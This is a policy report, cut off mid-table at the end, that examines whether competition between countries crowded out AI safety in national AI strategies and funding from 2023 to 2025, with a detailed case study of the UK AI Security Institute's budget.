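# Safety provisions in national AI strategies and funding programs, 2023 to 2025

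## What is the claim that competition crowded out AI safety, and how can it be tested?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's goals and measures for artificial intelligence (AI). Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, trace these strategies back to a Canadian one of 2017 and count 95 countries with a published strategy by the end of 2025. The early strategies dealt mostly with research funding, skilled workers and broad ethical commitments. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, several governments also promised to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, fund research into how such models fail, and set up state bodies for this work, which is known as AI safety.

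Within about two years, many observers had concluded that governments were abandoning AI safety because they wanted to win an international competition over AI. Considerable evidence supports this view, but its proponents have relied mainly on speeches, titles and laws, and very little on what governments spent on safety.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Most versions of the claim trace the change through three summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The signatories were most concerned about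 cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they gave developers of frontier models a particular responsibility for safety testing. They also endorsed "a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so promoting AI was part of the agenda from the start. Around the time of the summit, Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament.

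In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU named safety as one of three "inter-related goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity, according to the UK government's text of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). China did not sign the declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, voluntarily promised to write frameworks for keeping the risks of their models tolerable. The companies were to present those frameworks at the next summit, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026).

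That summit, which France called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *From Global Governance to Nationalism* (Bazoobandi, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2025) puts attendance at over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries, compared with about 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley. The final statement dealt with digital divides, jobs and the energy use of AI, though it still praised the work of Bletchley and Seoul on safety. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the statement with a list of signatories, which includes 58 states, among them China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom are not on the list.

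People remember Paris for the speech by the American vice president, JD Vance. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance began, according to The Spectator's transcript, and said the subject would be "AI opportunity". Nearly every later commentary repeats another line, reported by The Washington Times (2025): "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. Commentators less often quote his qualification, reported by The Daily Signal (2025), that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window".

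The missing US and British signatures are weaker evidence that competition crowded out safety than they appear to be. The US gave no reasons, though Vance's speech leaves little doubt about its attitude. Britain said that it agreed with much of the text but found too little in it on national security and the practical side of global governance. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had stayed away "apparently for contrary reasons". One may doubt Britain's explanation. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the prime minister's office denied following the Americans, but also that a British AI trade body welcomed the refusal and hoped it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. Still, if Britain refused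 to sign because the text did too little on security, its refusal does not show that it had given up on safety.

The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration at the next summit after Paris, held in New Delhi in February 2026. In the Indian embassy in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the word "safety" does not appear, and the text refers to "secure" and "trusted" AI instead. The word appears twelve times in the body of the Bletchley declaration, eight times in Seoul's and four times in Paris's. So the two countries came back as signatories in 2026, but to a declaration that no longer mentioned safety. Neither signatures nor word counts measure budgets. Summit declarations are also not national strategies, since each had a different host and guest list, and dozens of governments had to agree on every line.

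### Who makes the claim

The fullest statement of the claim is *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an article for the legal and security website Lawfare. It also starts from a word count. The word "safety" appears nowhere in the June 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies. Two years earlier, the G7 had drawn up a code of conduct that asked developers to test their models for biological threats. Kraus then discusses the Paris summit, the renaming of the British and American safety institutes, and a plan by the NATO alliance to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need. The domestic examples are the European Commission's withdrawal of a planned AI liability law, repeated delays of AI legislation in Britain, and a proposal in the US Congress to ban most state AI laws. Kraus gives competition between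 states as one of four causes, along with the Trump administration's influence, pressure from industry and the growing usefulness of AI itself. The article also lists a fair number of counterexamples, such as new American state laws and joint testing by several safety institutes, but Kraus judges them "increasingly the exception rather than the norm".

Others give competition the main role. Mark Scott of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, wrote on the last day of the Paris summit that competition was now "the North Star" for lawmakers. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) bases this on the summit itself, President Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the €50 billion of public money that the president of the European Commission announced for AI-related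 infrastructure. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, also for the Atlantic Council, Fuelle and Lang (2025) describe a dramatic shift since the start of 2025 towards winning "the global AI race". They also cite Virginia, whose governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, and Texas, whose legislators scaled theirs back. Bazoobandi and colleagues, at a German research institute, argue that rivalry between countries has weakened the rules against misuse. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) makes an academic version of the argument, saying that talk of innovation and geopolitical competition "eclipsed" an earlier debate on long-term safety.

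*Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* only partly supports the claim that competition crowded out AI safety, though its publisher, the German Marshall Fund, a think tank for relations between America and Europe, is often cited in support of it. The paper reports that Europeans perceive a full-scale American retreat because of the Vance speech, the renaming of the American institute, and an instruction from NIST, the federal standards agency, to partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. The rest argues that much American safety policy survived, including federal rules for high-impact uses of AI and a plan to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

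Supporters of the change describe it in much the same terms as its critics. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, celebrates the Paris speech, and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech "a much-needed paradigm shift". The rhetoric very probably did change, since both sides agree that it did, but both also had reason to exaggerate the speech's importance.

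This literature has two weaknesses. First, DFRLab's analysis describes AI policymaking as focused "almost exclusively on safety" until recently. That cannot be right for governments that had been writing strategies about research and growth since 2017, or even for the Bletchley Declaration, which opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. A retreat from a summit agenda would also be a smaller change than a retreat from national policy. Second, the large sums in these articles are public support for building or adopting AI, and an increase in that support does not by itself show a cut in safety funding. For safety, Kraus gives only the £100 million that Britain announced in 2023 for the task force that became its institute, with no later figure for comparison. The other commentaries give no safety figures.

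### What counts as a strategy, and what counts as safety

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a national AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin count any document that is strictly about AI and covers an entire country, so "action plans" and "policy frameworks" qualify, while general digital strategies and plans for a single sector or the civil service do not. A US executive order on AI can also qualify. The EU's plans are regional strategies under this definition, and one has to read them alongside the member states' plans.

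A safety provision is a commitment, in a strategy, law or budget, to study, test for, prevent or respond to harm from AI systems. One form is evaluation, which means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it can fail. AI security means protection against the hostile use of AI and against attacks on AI systems. It overlaps with safety, since both cover a model that helps someone build a weapon, but it excludes accidents and systems that act against their makers' intentions when no hostile actor is involved. Ethics concerns the values that the use of AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy or human dignity. A statement in favor of fairness counts only as ethics, but funding to check whether a benefits system wrongly rejects certain applicants also counts as a safety provision.

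Not everyone who cares about the harms of AI wants to group them under the word "safety". In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the move in Paris away from the "AI safety" framing.

If a government puts 40 million into a cyber defense program that uses AI, the classification depends on what the money buys. Software that spots intruders in hospital networks is ordinary cybersecurity and counts as AI promotion, because AI is the tool and the harm comes from human attackers. Protecting the hospitals against attackers who use AI models to write malicious code is AI security, and at least partly safety, because it responds to a harm that AI systems help to cause. Paying a team to measure how well new models can write such code is evaluation and counts fully as safety. Budget documents often describe all of this in one line. In that case,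 it is best to report two totals, one with the doubtful line and one without, and check whether the conclusion holds with both.

### Four kinds of budget figure

Funding figures are also ambiguous because they can refer to four different amounts. A budget request is the amount a government asks its legislature for, which the legislature may refuse. An appropriation is the amount the legislature grants by law. The outturn is the amount the ministry or agency has spent by the end of the year. Announced money is the least precise of the four. It is a sum that a politician names in a speech or strategy, often covering several years and sometimes presented alongside private pledges. For example, the €50 billion of European public money announced in Paris came with €150 billion that companies said they would invest.

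Suppose a minister announces 100 million for safety over five years, or 20 million a year. The legislature appropriates 18 million for the first year, but the new institute is slow to hire and spends only 12 million. A year later, the government requests 20 million. Anyone who compares that request with the original 100 million will report a four-fifths cut, even though the program is growing. A comparison is reliable only if both figures are of the same kind, cover the same length of time, and are adjusted for inflation.

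Published totals seldom allow this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, warns that reported AI figures mix actual spending with soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans, and that some cover only research while others include military AI. Its own attempt at a common measure, released with the European Commission in September 2025, shows how much scope matters. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* puts AI investment in the EU in 2023 at €257 billion, of which €69 billion was public. But research and development made up only 13 percent of the total, or roughly €33 billion, according to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*. The statisticians estimated these figures partly from the proportion of patents and university courses that deal with AI, and their framework has no category for safety.

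### The claim in four parts

"Competition crowded out safety" packs together four statements, and each can be true while the others are false:

1. Governments gave safety less room in the wording of their strategies.
2. Governments spent less money on safety.
3. Safety received a smaller share of all public money for AI.
4. Competition between countries caused these changes.

Testing for changes in wording requires comparing documents of the same kind from the same government. It also requires reading the commitments as well as counting words, since a ministry can replace "safety" with "security" without changing the work, or drop the work and keep the word. Simple coding misses a lot of this. Faveri and Bhasin, for instance, record only whether a theme is present in a strategy, so a chapter and a passing sentence score the same.

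The amount of money for safety and its share of AI funding don't always move together. The safety share is the money for safety provisions divided by all public money for AI in the same program and period. The invented cases below all start from a year in which safety gets 10 out of 100.

| Invented case | Safety money | All public AI money | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 100 | 10% |
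| Safety doubles, promotion grows much faster | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Safety halves, promotion stays the same | 5 | 95 | about 5% |
| Safety falls a little, promotion falls by more than half | 8 | 50 | 16% |

Safety can end up with almost the same share of the AI budget whether its funding is doubled or halved, depending on how the total changes. If safety funding is halved but the total falls by more, safety's share rises, and a ministry could truthfully present the larger share as a new priority.

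Whether the sum spent on safety or its share of funding matters more depends on what one thinks safety work has to keep up with. Promotion money buys chips and buildings, while evaluation money goes largely to staff, so buying one big computer can halve safety's share without eliminating any testers' jobs. On that view, the sum matters more. But if the extra money brings more capable systems into wider use, there is more to test, and a safety budget of 20 may cover less of the need than 10 did before. Both figures are necessary, and a fall in the share alone does not show that anyone took money away from safety.

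The causal part of the claim is the hardest to test, because crowding out means that safety received less than it would have without the competition, and that alternative can't be observed. A safety budget that rose from 10 to 20 could still have been crowded out if officials had planned for 40 and moved the difference to a computing program to catch up with a rival. A fall from 10 to 5 might have another cause, such as the finance ministry halving every research program that year. Speeches about a race are at most evidence of motive. Better evidence would be a cut that followed a competitive shock rather than an earlier election, records of officials trading safety money for AI promotion, or a difference in safety funding between governments under strong competitive pressure and those under little.

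## Did safety lose ground in the wording of national strategies?

None of the studies that compare many national AI strategies shows that safety became less prominent after 2022. They are also poor evidence that it remained as prominent as before, since most did not measure safety separately and some cover only strategies written before ChatGPT. They do show that these documents focused mainly on promoting AI from the start, so a 2025 strategy that deals mostly with growth does not necessarily mark a change.

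### The largest count

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies, counting updated strategies separately. They read the documents once to list themes, grouped into goals, approaches and principles, then reread each document and recorded whether it contained each theme. Support for national research appeared in 71 strategies, ethical use of AI in 68, building national capacity in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Only 23 strategies had human rights as a goal, and 15 had national security. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that the figure for national security may be low because governments cover it in separate security strategies.

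The ambition to lead in AI appeared in these documents in every year from 2017, so competition was already a theme before the Paris summit. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) found a similar tone in 22 European strategies, all dating from 2017 to 2020. Their drafters combined fear with hope to create urgency, partly by warning about falling behind.

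Faveri and Bhasin's sample contains few strategies from the period this report covers, with 6 from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 5 from 2025. For earlier years, it contains 3 from 2017, 5 from 2018, 18 from 2019, 9 from 2020, 11 from 2021 and 5 from 2022. Their charts show the number of strategies per year that contain a theme, so a theme that every government included would still drop from 12 to 5 between 2024 and 2025. Percentages would normally solve this, but Faveri and Bhasin decided against them because the yearly groups are so small. In 2017, for instance, one strategy is a third of the total.

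The study reports no theme that fell after 2022. The changes it describes began after 2020, when strategies became more alike in their economic and research goals and more of them mentioned reliability and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a result). The sample has 35 strategies up to 2020 and 39 after it, so the larger number of documents probably doesn't fully explain the increase. Both principles are close to safety, so their rise is mild evidence against a general retreat, though the study doesn't report how much of it came after 2022.

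Three entries in the codebook mention safety: "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". The study's discussion gives no totals for them, and totals would be hard to interpret because each entry combines safety with something else. Under the first entry, for example, a promise to protect government databases and a program to test models for dangerous abilities could each be coded as 1. Faveri and Bhasin say that second-generation plans give more weight to "safety frameworks", along with computing power, data and skilled workers, but they did not count this. They recommend adding safety frameworks to the codebook in future work.

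### Recent studies of older strategies

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, describe their sample as "15-20" strategies and list 20 countries. They found economic competitiveness in 95 percent of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90 percent, ethical or responsible AI in 85 percent and national security in 45 percent. Safety is not one of their twelve categories. They also describe a wave of strategies from 2021 to 2025 that better balanced economic goals with ethical and regulatory ones. This would be evidence against the claim that safety lost ground if the documents came from those years.

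The newest strategy in their list is Britain's, from September 2021, and the supposed wave includes only Britain, Brazil and Australia. They list a 2018 strategy for Sweden and 2020 strategies for Italy and Spain, although Faveri and Bhasin cite 2024 strategies for all three. The percentages therefore describe the period before ChatGPT. Azin and Zandhessami's ratings of how thoroughly each strategy developed its objectives, based on prominence, detail and resources, are more useful. Ethics appeared in most strategies, but many developed it only superficially. The number of strategies that mention ethics could therefore stay high even if their commitments weakened further.

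In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) compares strategies that 25 countries published between January 2018 and June 2025. The comparison covers eight subjects, including ethics, regulation, public investment and skills, but not safety. Radu concludes that a "pro-innovation paradigm" continues to dominate, with sustained emphasis on research capacity and computing infrastructure. This describes a long-standing priority, so it doesn't support the idea that governments turned to promoting AI only in 2025.

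### Which document represents a country?

In *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), an article for the LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers tried to measure what national AI strategies emphasize. They scored the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores depend on what a text is about, so two governments can get similar scores even if they use different words. Antoine and Chalmers then grouped countries with similar profiles into four clusters.

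The clusters don't match the usual division into American, European and Chinese models. The United States is in a growth-oriented group with Britain, Sweden, Italy, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. China is grouped with India, Japan and Singapore, while France and Germany are grouped with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. If competitive pressure determined what governments write, one might expect the American and Chinese strategies to be more alike. This is a weak test, though, because the article uses only one document per country and doesn't score safety.

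The American position also depends on the choice of document. Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of 2025, which put the country in the growth-oriented cluster. They write that the same administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and narrower text, would put it elsewhere on the map. A researcher who compared the two official documents would find a change of emphasis within a year, but much of it would come from the difference between a general plan and advice to legislators.

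The same difficulty affects comparisons over longer periods. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines texts by international bodies and the EU. The leading themes it identifies in a set of European guidelines from 2019 include trustworthy and ethical AI, while those in the EU's AI Act of 2024 include risk, human oversight, and health and safety. Safety wording appears more prominent in the later text, but the guidelines are voluntary guidance by an expert group, while the Act is a law and has to define risks and duties regardless of the political mood.

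Even with comparable documents, Antoine and Chalmers's main measure could mislead because it weighs language on ethics and regulation against language on growth and innovation. A government that kept every sentence on regulation but added three chapters on data centers would move towards the growth end of the scale, just as if it had cut the regulation chapter.

### African strategies

The only cross-national study that directly rates safety is Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which covers thirteen African countries and the African Union. It draws on their strategies or policy frameworks and on 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. The study rates the emphasis on development as high in all fourteen strategies. It rates the emphasis on safety as high in two countries, Morocco and Nigeria, medium-high in four, medium in South Africa and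 low in the other six. The safety rating also covers ethics and governance in general.

Where safety appears, it mostly concerns disinformation, privacy, biased systems, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria's strategy contains a formal risk assessment framework, and Kenya's discusses the power of technology platforms and the extraction of data by foreign companies. Iluobe and Selvan found little on the concentration of power through AI or the risks of increasingly capable frontier models. This is a large gap if safety mainly means the agenda of the Bletchley summit, but it is less surprising for governments that mostly import AI. Iluobe and Selvan attribute the pattern partly to the urgency of catching up economically. They reject the argument that safety can wait, because some of the harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts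 helped inflame ethnic tensions.

Catching up is also a form of competition, but the study can't show that it displaced safety. It rates each strategy once and reports no trend, so a low score may mean that a government never gave safety much attention.

The study does allow a comparison between strategies and what leaders say in public, since nine countries have a rating for both:

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
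|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

In four of the nine countries, the speeches score lower on safety than the strategy, and they score higher only in South Africa. Ethiopia has the widest gap. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI", yet the country's strategy has one of the better safety ratings. The scores are coarse judgments by two readers, but they are a reason to doubt that a strategy's content can be inferred from a politician's speech, as much of the commentary on Paris assumes.

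### What the methods miss

A graded scale could show that a strategy's safety language had been diluted, which a count of themes would miss. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes such a scale from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose researchers scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of 24 kinds of risk. Good coverage requires clear and specific references with several sentences of description, so a shortened safety chapter could score lower. But the archive they used contains many kinds of AI governance documents, is especially strong on American federal ones, and doesn't supply a series of national strategies to compare over time.

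The count of 68 strategies with ethical commitments also cannot be used to measure commitments to safety. Faveri and Bhasin's ethics theme includes privacy, transparency, human dignity and inclusion, so a government could abandon every plan to test AI models and still score a 1 for its paragraph on privacy. Conversely, if a government replaced general language about fairness with a funded program of model evaluations, a count of ethics terms would wrongly show a decline.

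*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) avoids this confusion by looking for specific duties to assess systemic risks, evaluate and verify models, observe prohibitions and monitor for breaches, and report serious incidents. For each duty, it records the instrument with the most legal force. These categories are much closer to safety provisions than "ethics" is. However, the survey covers the rules in force across different kinds of instruments and offers no earlier survey for comparison.

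Counting the word "safety" is also an unreliable way to compare national strategies, because the word refers to different things in different places. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares American, EU and Chinese texts on AI governance from 2023 to 2025. It measures how strongly words are associated, on a scale where 0 means that two words occur together as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they always occur together. "Safety" is most strongly associated with "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and with "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). The Chinese term, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is most strongly associated with "stability" (0.24). A count like the one Kraus made for the G7 can reveal a change within one series of similar statements, but a count across countries would combine mentions of product safety, technical reliability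 and public order.

Faveri and Bhasin's language restriction leaves out parts of the world. They say they excluded 11 strategies for not being in English, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages, including six from Spanish-speaking Latin America. They could not obtain the strategies of ten more countries, including Ghana and Senegal. Iluobe and Selvan rated Ghana medium-high on safety and Senegal low.

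The set of countries publishing strategies also changes from year to year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, national strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. Faveri and Bhasin's examples from 2024 include Jamaica, Zambia and Bangladesh as well as Ireland and Sweden. If newcomers write less about testing frontier models because they have no companies that build them, the average attention to safety would fall even if no government removed a line from its strategy.

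### Evidence of change over time

An index of government commitments on responsible AI comes closest to a measurement before and after the supposed retreat. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues produced the first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024). The second, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), covers 135 countries and has a "Trust and Safety" dimension and separate indicators for safety and security and for cybersecurity. According to the press release in EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the average number of topics covered by a country's policy frameworks rose between the editions from 8.2 to 11.1 in the richer countries of the Global North and from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South. The release names safety and security as one of the fastest-growing areas.

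This contradicts the broadest version of the claim, that governments everywhere have been dropping safety from their policies. But the index includes laws, guidelines and other government frameworks as well as strategies, so a government's older safety guidelines still count if they remain in force after it publishes a strategy devoted to growth. In the Global South, 78 percent of the recorded framework cases are non-binding, and Financial Nigeria reports that evidence of implementation exists in only 55 percent of cases worldwide. The organizers also changed the framework, indicators and scoring for the second edition, according to their methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), so part of the increase may come from the new method.

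The evidence fits an increase in promotion of AI, with the amount of safety text roughly constant, better than it fits a general decline in safety text. But nobody has measured whether the amount of safety text stayed constant, and the more cautious conclusion is that these studies establish neither pattern for 2023 to 2025. Promotion was already so common in the early strategies that counting themes could hardly show an increase. For example, research support appears in 71 of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 documents.

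Zhumadilov's project, *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, would remove some of these obstacles. It uses language models, with human checks, to score strategies published in many languages by 86 countries between 2017 and 2026. Each score gives the share of a strategy's emphasis that falls on a particular frame, or way of presenting AI. So far Zhumadilov has reported that most strategies combine several frames and that building capacity is the most common emphasis, but has not reported a trend over time. Because the scores are shares, one would also need to compare the length and content of the safety passages to tell whether safety lost ground.

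Researchers can avoid the problem of a changing sample only by comparing successive strategies from the same governments. Radu's *The second generation of national AI strategies* does this for Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, comparing each government's first strategy with its update. All eight updates appeared between 2020 and 2022, so they cannot show how these governments rewrote their commitments after the Bletchley or Paris summits.

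## Did the United Kingdom cut safety when it turned to growth?

Britain dropped a promised law on the most powerful AI models after it turned to growth in 2025, but it kept funding its AI safety institute. The institute's planned research budget fell from £69 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2026–27, while the budget of the unit in the same department that pays for AI computing and investments in British AI companies rose by £150 million. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, far more than the planned £9 million cut. Governments of both main parties wrote the British plans, so the plans can be compared over time, which was not possible in the cross-national studies.

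### Growth, then safety, then growth again

The British government emphasised growth before it turned to safety. In March 2023, the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, one of which covered safety, security and robustness. Within months, ministers were preparing the Bletchley summit and talking mostly about safety. A parliamentary committee asked Viscount Camrose, then a minister, about this change. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he conceded that the white paper's tone had "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety", but insisted that its content had not.

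In February 2024, the government responded to the consultation on the white paper. It kept the five principles and argued that developers of the most capable models would eventually need binding duties, but declined to legislate until it understood the risks better. It also promised £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. An MP asked how much of this money regulators had received. According to the answer published by Parallel Parliament, the department was still designing a way to distribute the money and would allocate it during 2024–25 and 2025–26.

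The 2025 strategy looks like a retreat from safety compared with the Bletchley summit, but compared with the white paper of early 2023, it looks more like a return to the usual British position after about a year in which safety came first.

In January 2025, the Labour government elected in July 2024 published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written for it by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most of the plan's 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skilled workers, and the use of AI in business and public services. Two are clearly safety provisions. One is to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, and the other is to support AI assurance, meaning services that check whether an AI system works as its maker claims. Three more are partly about safety. They cover the security of AI infrastructure, regulators' ability to handle AI, and official guidance that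 regulators should enable "safe" innovation.

That is not many, but the white paper was about regulation and so had to discuss harm, whereas the Action Plan was about economic opportunity. A fairer comparison is between the plan and the progress report that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a year later. According to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), subtitled "One Year On", the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments. Safety still had its own section, in which DSIT called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth" and listed these amounts:

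| Measure | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £240 million | Model testing and safety research |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | New ways of checking AI systems |
| Regulators' Pioneer Fund | £8.9 million | Mostly promotion, by helping regulators support new products |
| AI Capability Fund | £3.6 million | AI skills for regulators |

If the £10 million promised in 2024 became the AI Capability Fund, regulators received only about a third of it under that name. The section also includes measures that have little to do with safety, such as "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI products that current rules hinder.

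Political attention had clearly moved toward growth. The progress report's forewords, by the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, do not mention the institute. Kendall wrote that the plan would succeed only if people were confident that AI was safe, but the measures that followed were a unit studying the future of work and a training program. In the memorandum explaining its 2026–27 budget, DSIT (2026) listed "Technology You Can Trust" as one of its four priorities, with progress measured by how many adults and children come across harmful content online. DSIT also measures how many businesses adopt AI, but it has no measure for the risks of advanced models.

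### The law that did not come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. On 15 January 2025, two days after the Action Plan came out, a minister told MPs that the government still intended to introduce "new, binding requirements" for these companies (UK Parliament, 2025). The requirements would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, and the law would also make the safety institute permanent.

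Ministers' answers changed over the following months. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals, a financial regulator oversees it in banks, and nobody has to license the underlying model. In October, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute's advisory role would expand to include binding regulation. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, acknowledged that the most advanced systems pose distinct risks, but described the institute's task as research into them.

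By May 2026, the government no longer mentioned the promised law when describing its policy. When asked in the House of Commons what the government was doing to ensure responsible development, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan named the institute, the assurance industry and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. None of these requires a developer to do anything before releasing a model. The institute does test models before release, but companies take part voluntarily.

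The clearest loss for safety in the British case is the law that ministers promised but never introduced. A budget comparison would not show this loss, because the law would have cost the state very little. Britain never had such a law, so the government dropped a promise rather than repealing an existing protection. Ministers repeated the promise after they had adopted the growth plan, which complicates the simplest version of the claim that growth replaced safety. They gave it up gradually afterwards, and in parliamentary answers they mentioned economic benefits without explaining why the bill never appeared.

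### From the taskforce to the Spending Review

Much of the commentary on Britain starts from the £100 million that the government announced in April 2023 for its Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. At first, the government wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own capability in these models and encourage their adoption, as well as make sure they were safe and reliable. In September 2023, it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated it on risk. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute two months later, so money that the government had partly intended for promoting AI went to safety.

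The institute later awarded research funding of its own. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the government announced £8.5 million for research into "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on society as a whole. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the institute would spend £4 million of this on about 20 projects in the first phase.

The first large cut was to promotion. In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved about £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the Conservatives: £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a pool of publicly funded computers for AI researchers. Labour said the Conservatives had not set aside any money for the projects. Taken alone, the second half of 2024 could suggest that Britain was cutting promotion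 and preserving safety.

The Spending Review of June 2025 revived a supercomputer project at Edinburgh that the same government had shelved ten months earlier. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set all departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their investment budgets up to 2029–30. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute and up to £750 million for the supercomputer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Part of the apparent surge in promotion was therefore the return of a shelved project at a slightly lower price.

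Reeves also announced £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but official descriptions of this sum differ. Highways Magazine reported that it would run from 2026–27 to 2029–30 and pay for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, along with fellowships, scholarships, university courses and a fund for AI in the public sector. In the "One Year On" report, Starmer described the whole £2 billion as money for computing. DSIT's annual report (2026) put the cost of the twentyfold expansion at £1 billion. It is also unclear whether the £2 billion includes the institute's £240 million. Safety's share of the total would be about 12 percent if it does and about 11 percent if it doesn't.

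The institute's yearly budgets are a better guide to changes in safety funding than a comparison of £240 million with the original £100 million. The first sum is a budget for four years and the second was start-up money for a group with a partly different purpose, so they don't show that safety funding more than doubled.

### What the institute gets each year

The published series begins in April 2025, when DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025–26, out of a research and development (R&D) budget of £13.9 billion. That October, DSIT (2025) published plans to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, which adds up to the £240 million in the Spending Review. DSIT then raised the 2025–26 budget to £69 million, according to its *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*. The planned budget for 2026–27 stayed at £60 million, which is £9 million, or 13 percent, below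 the revised 2025–26 budget and 9 percent below the original £66 million.

The £60 million will also lose value because it doesn't rise with inflation. If prices rise 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, a fifth less than the revised budget for 2025–26.

DSIT has described this settlement in two conflicting ways. In a footnote to the October 2025 plans, it said the funding was "to maintain current operations". Three months later, in the "One Year On" report, it said it had backed the institute with £240 million to "expand" its work on testing, safety research and resilience. The yearly figures fit the footnote much better. The settlement contains no money for growth, though the institute might still expand its work on a smaller budget, for example by getting companies and foundations to share research costs.

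The fall in the institute's budget was not part of a general squeeze on research. The Treasury required every department to find savings of at least 5 percent, but DSIT's R&D budget still rose by 3.5 percent in 2026–27. These are the main changes related to AI in that year's budget, together with the department's total:

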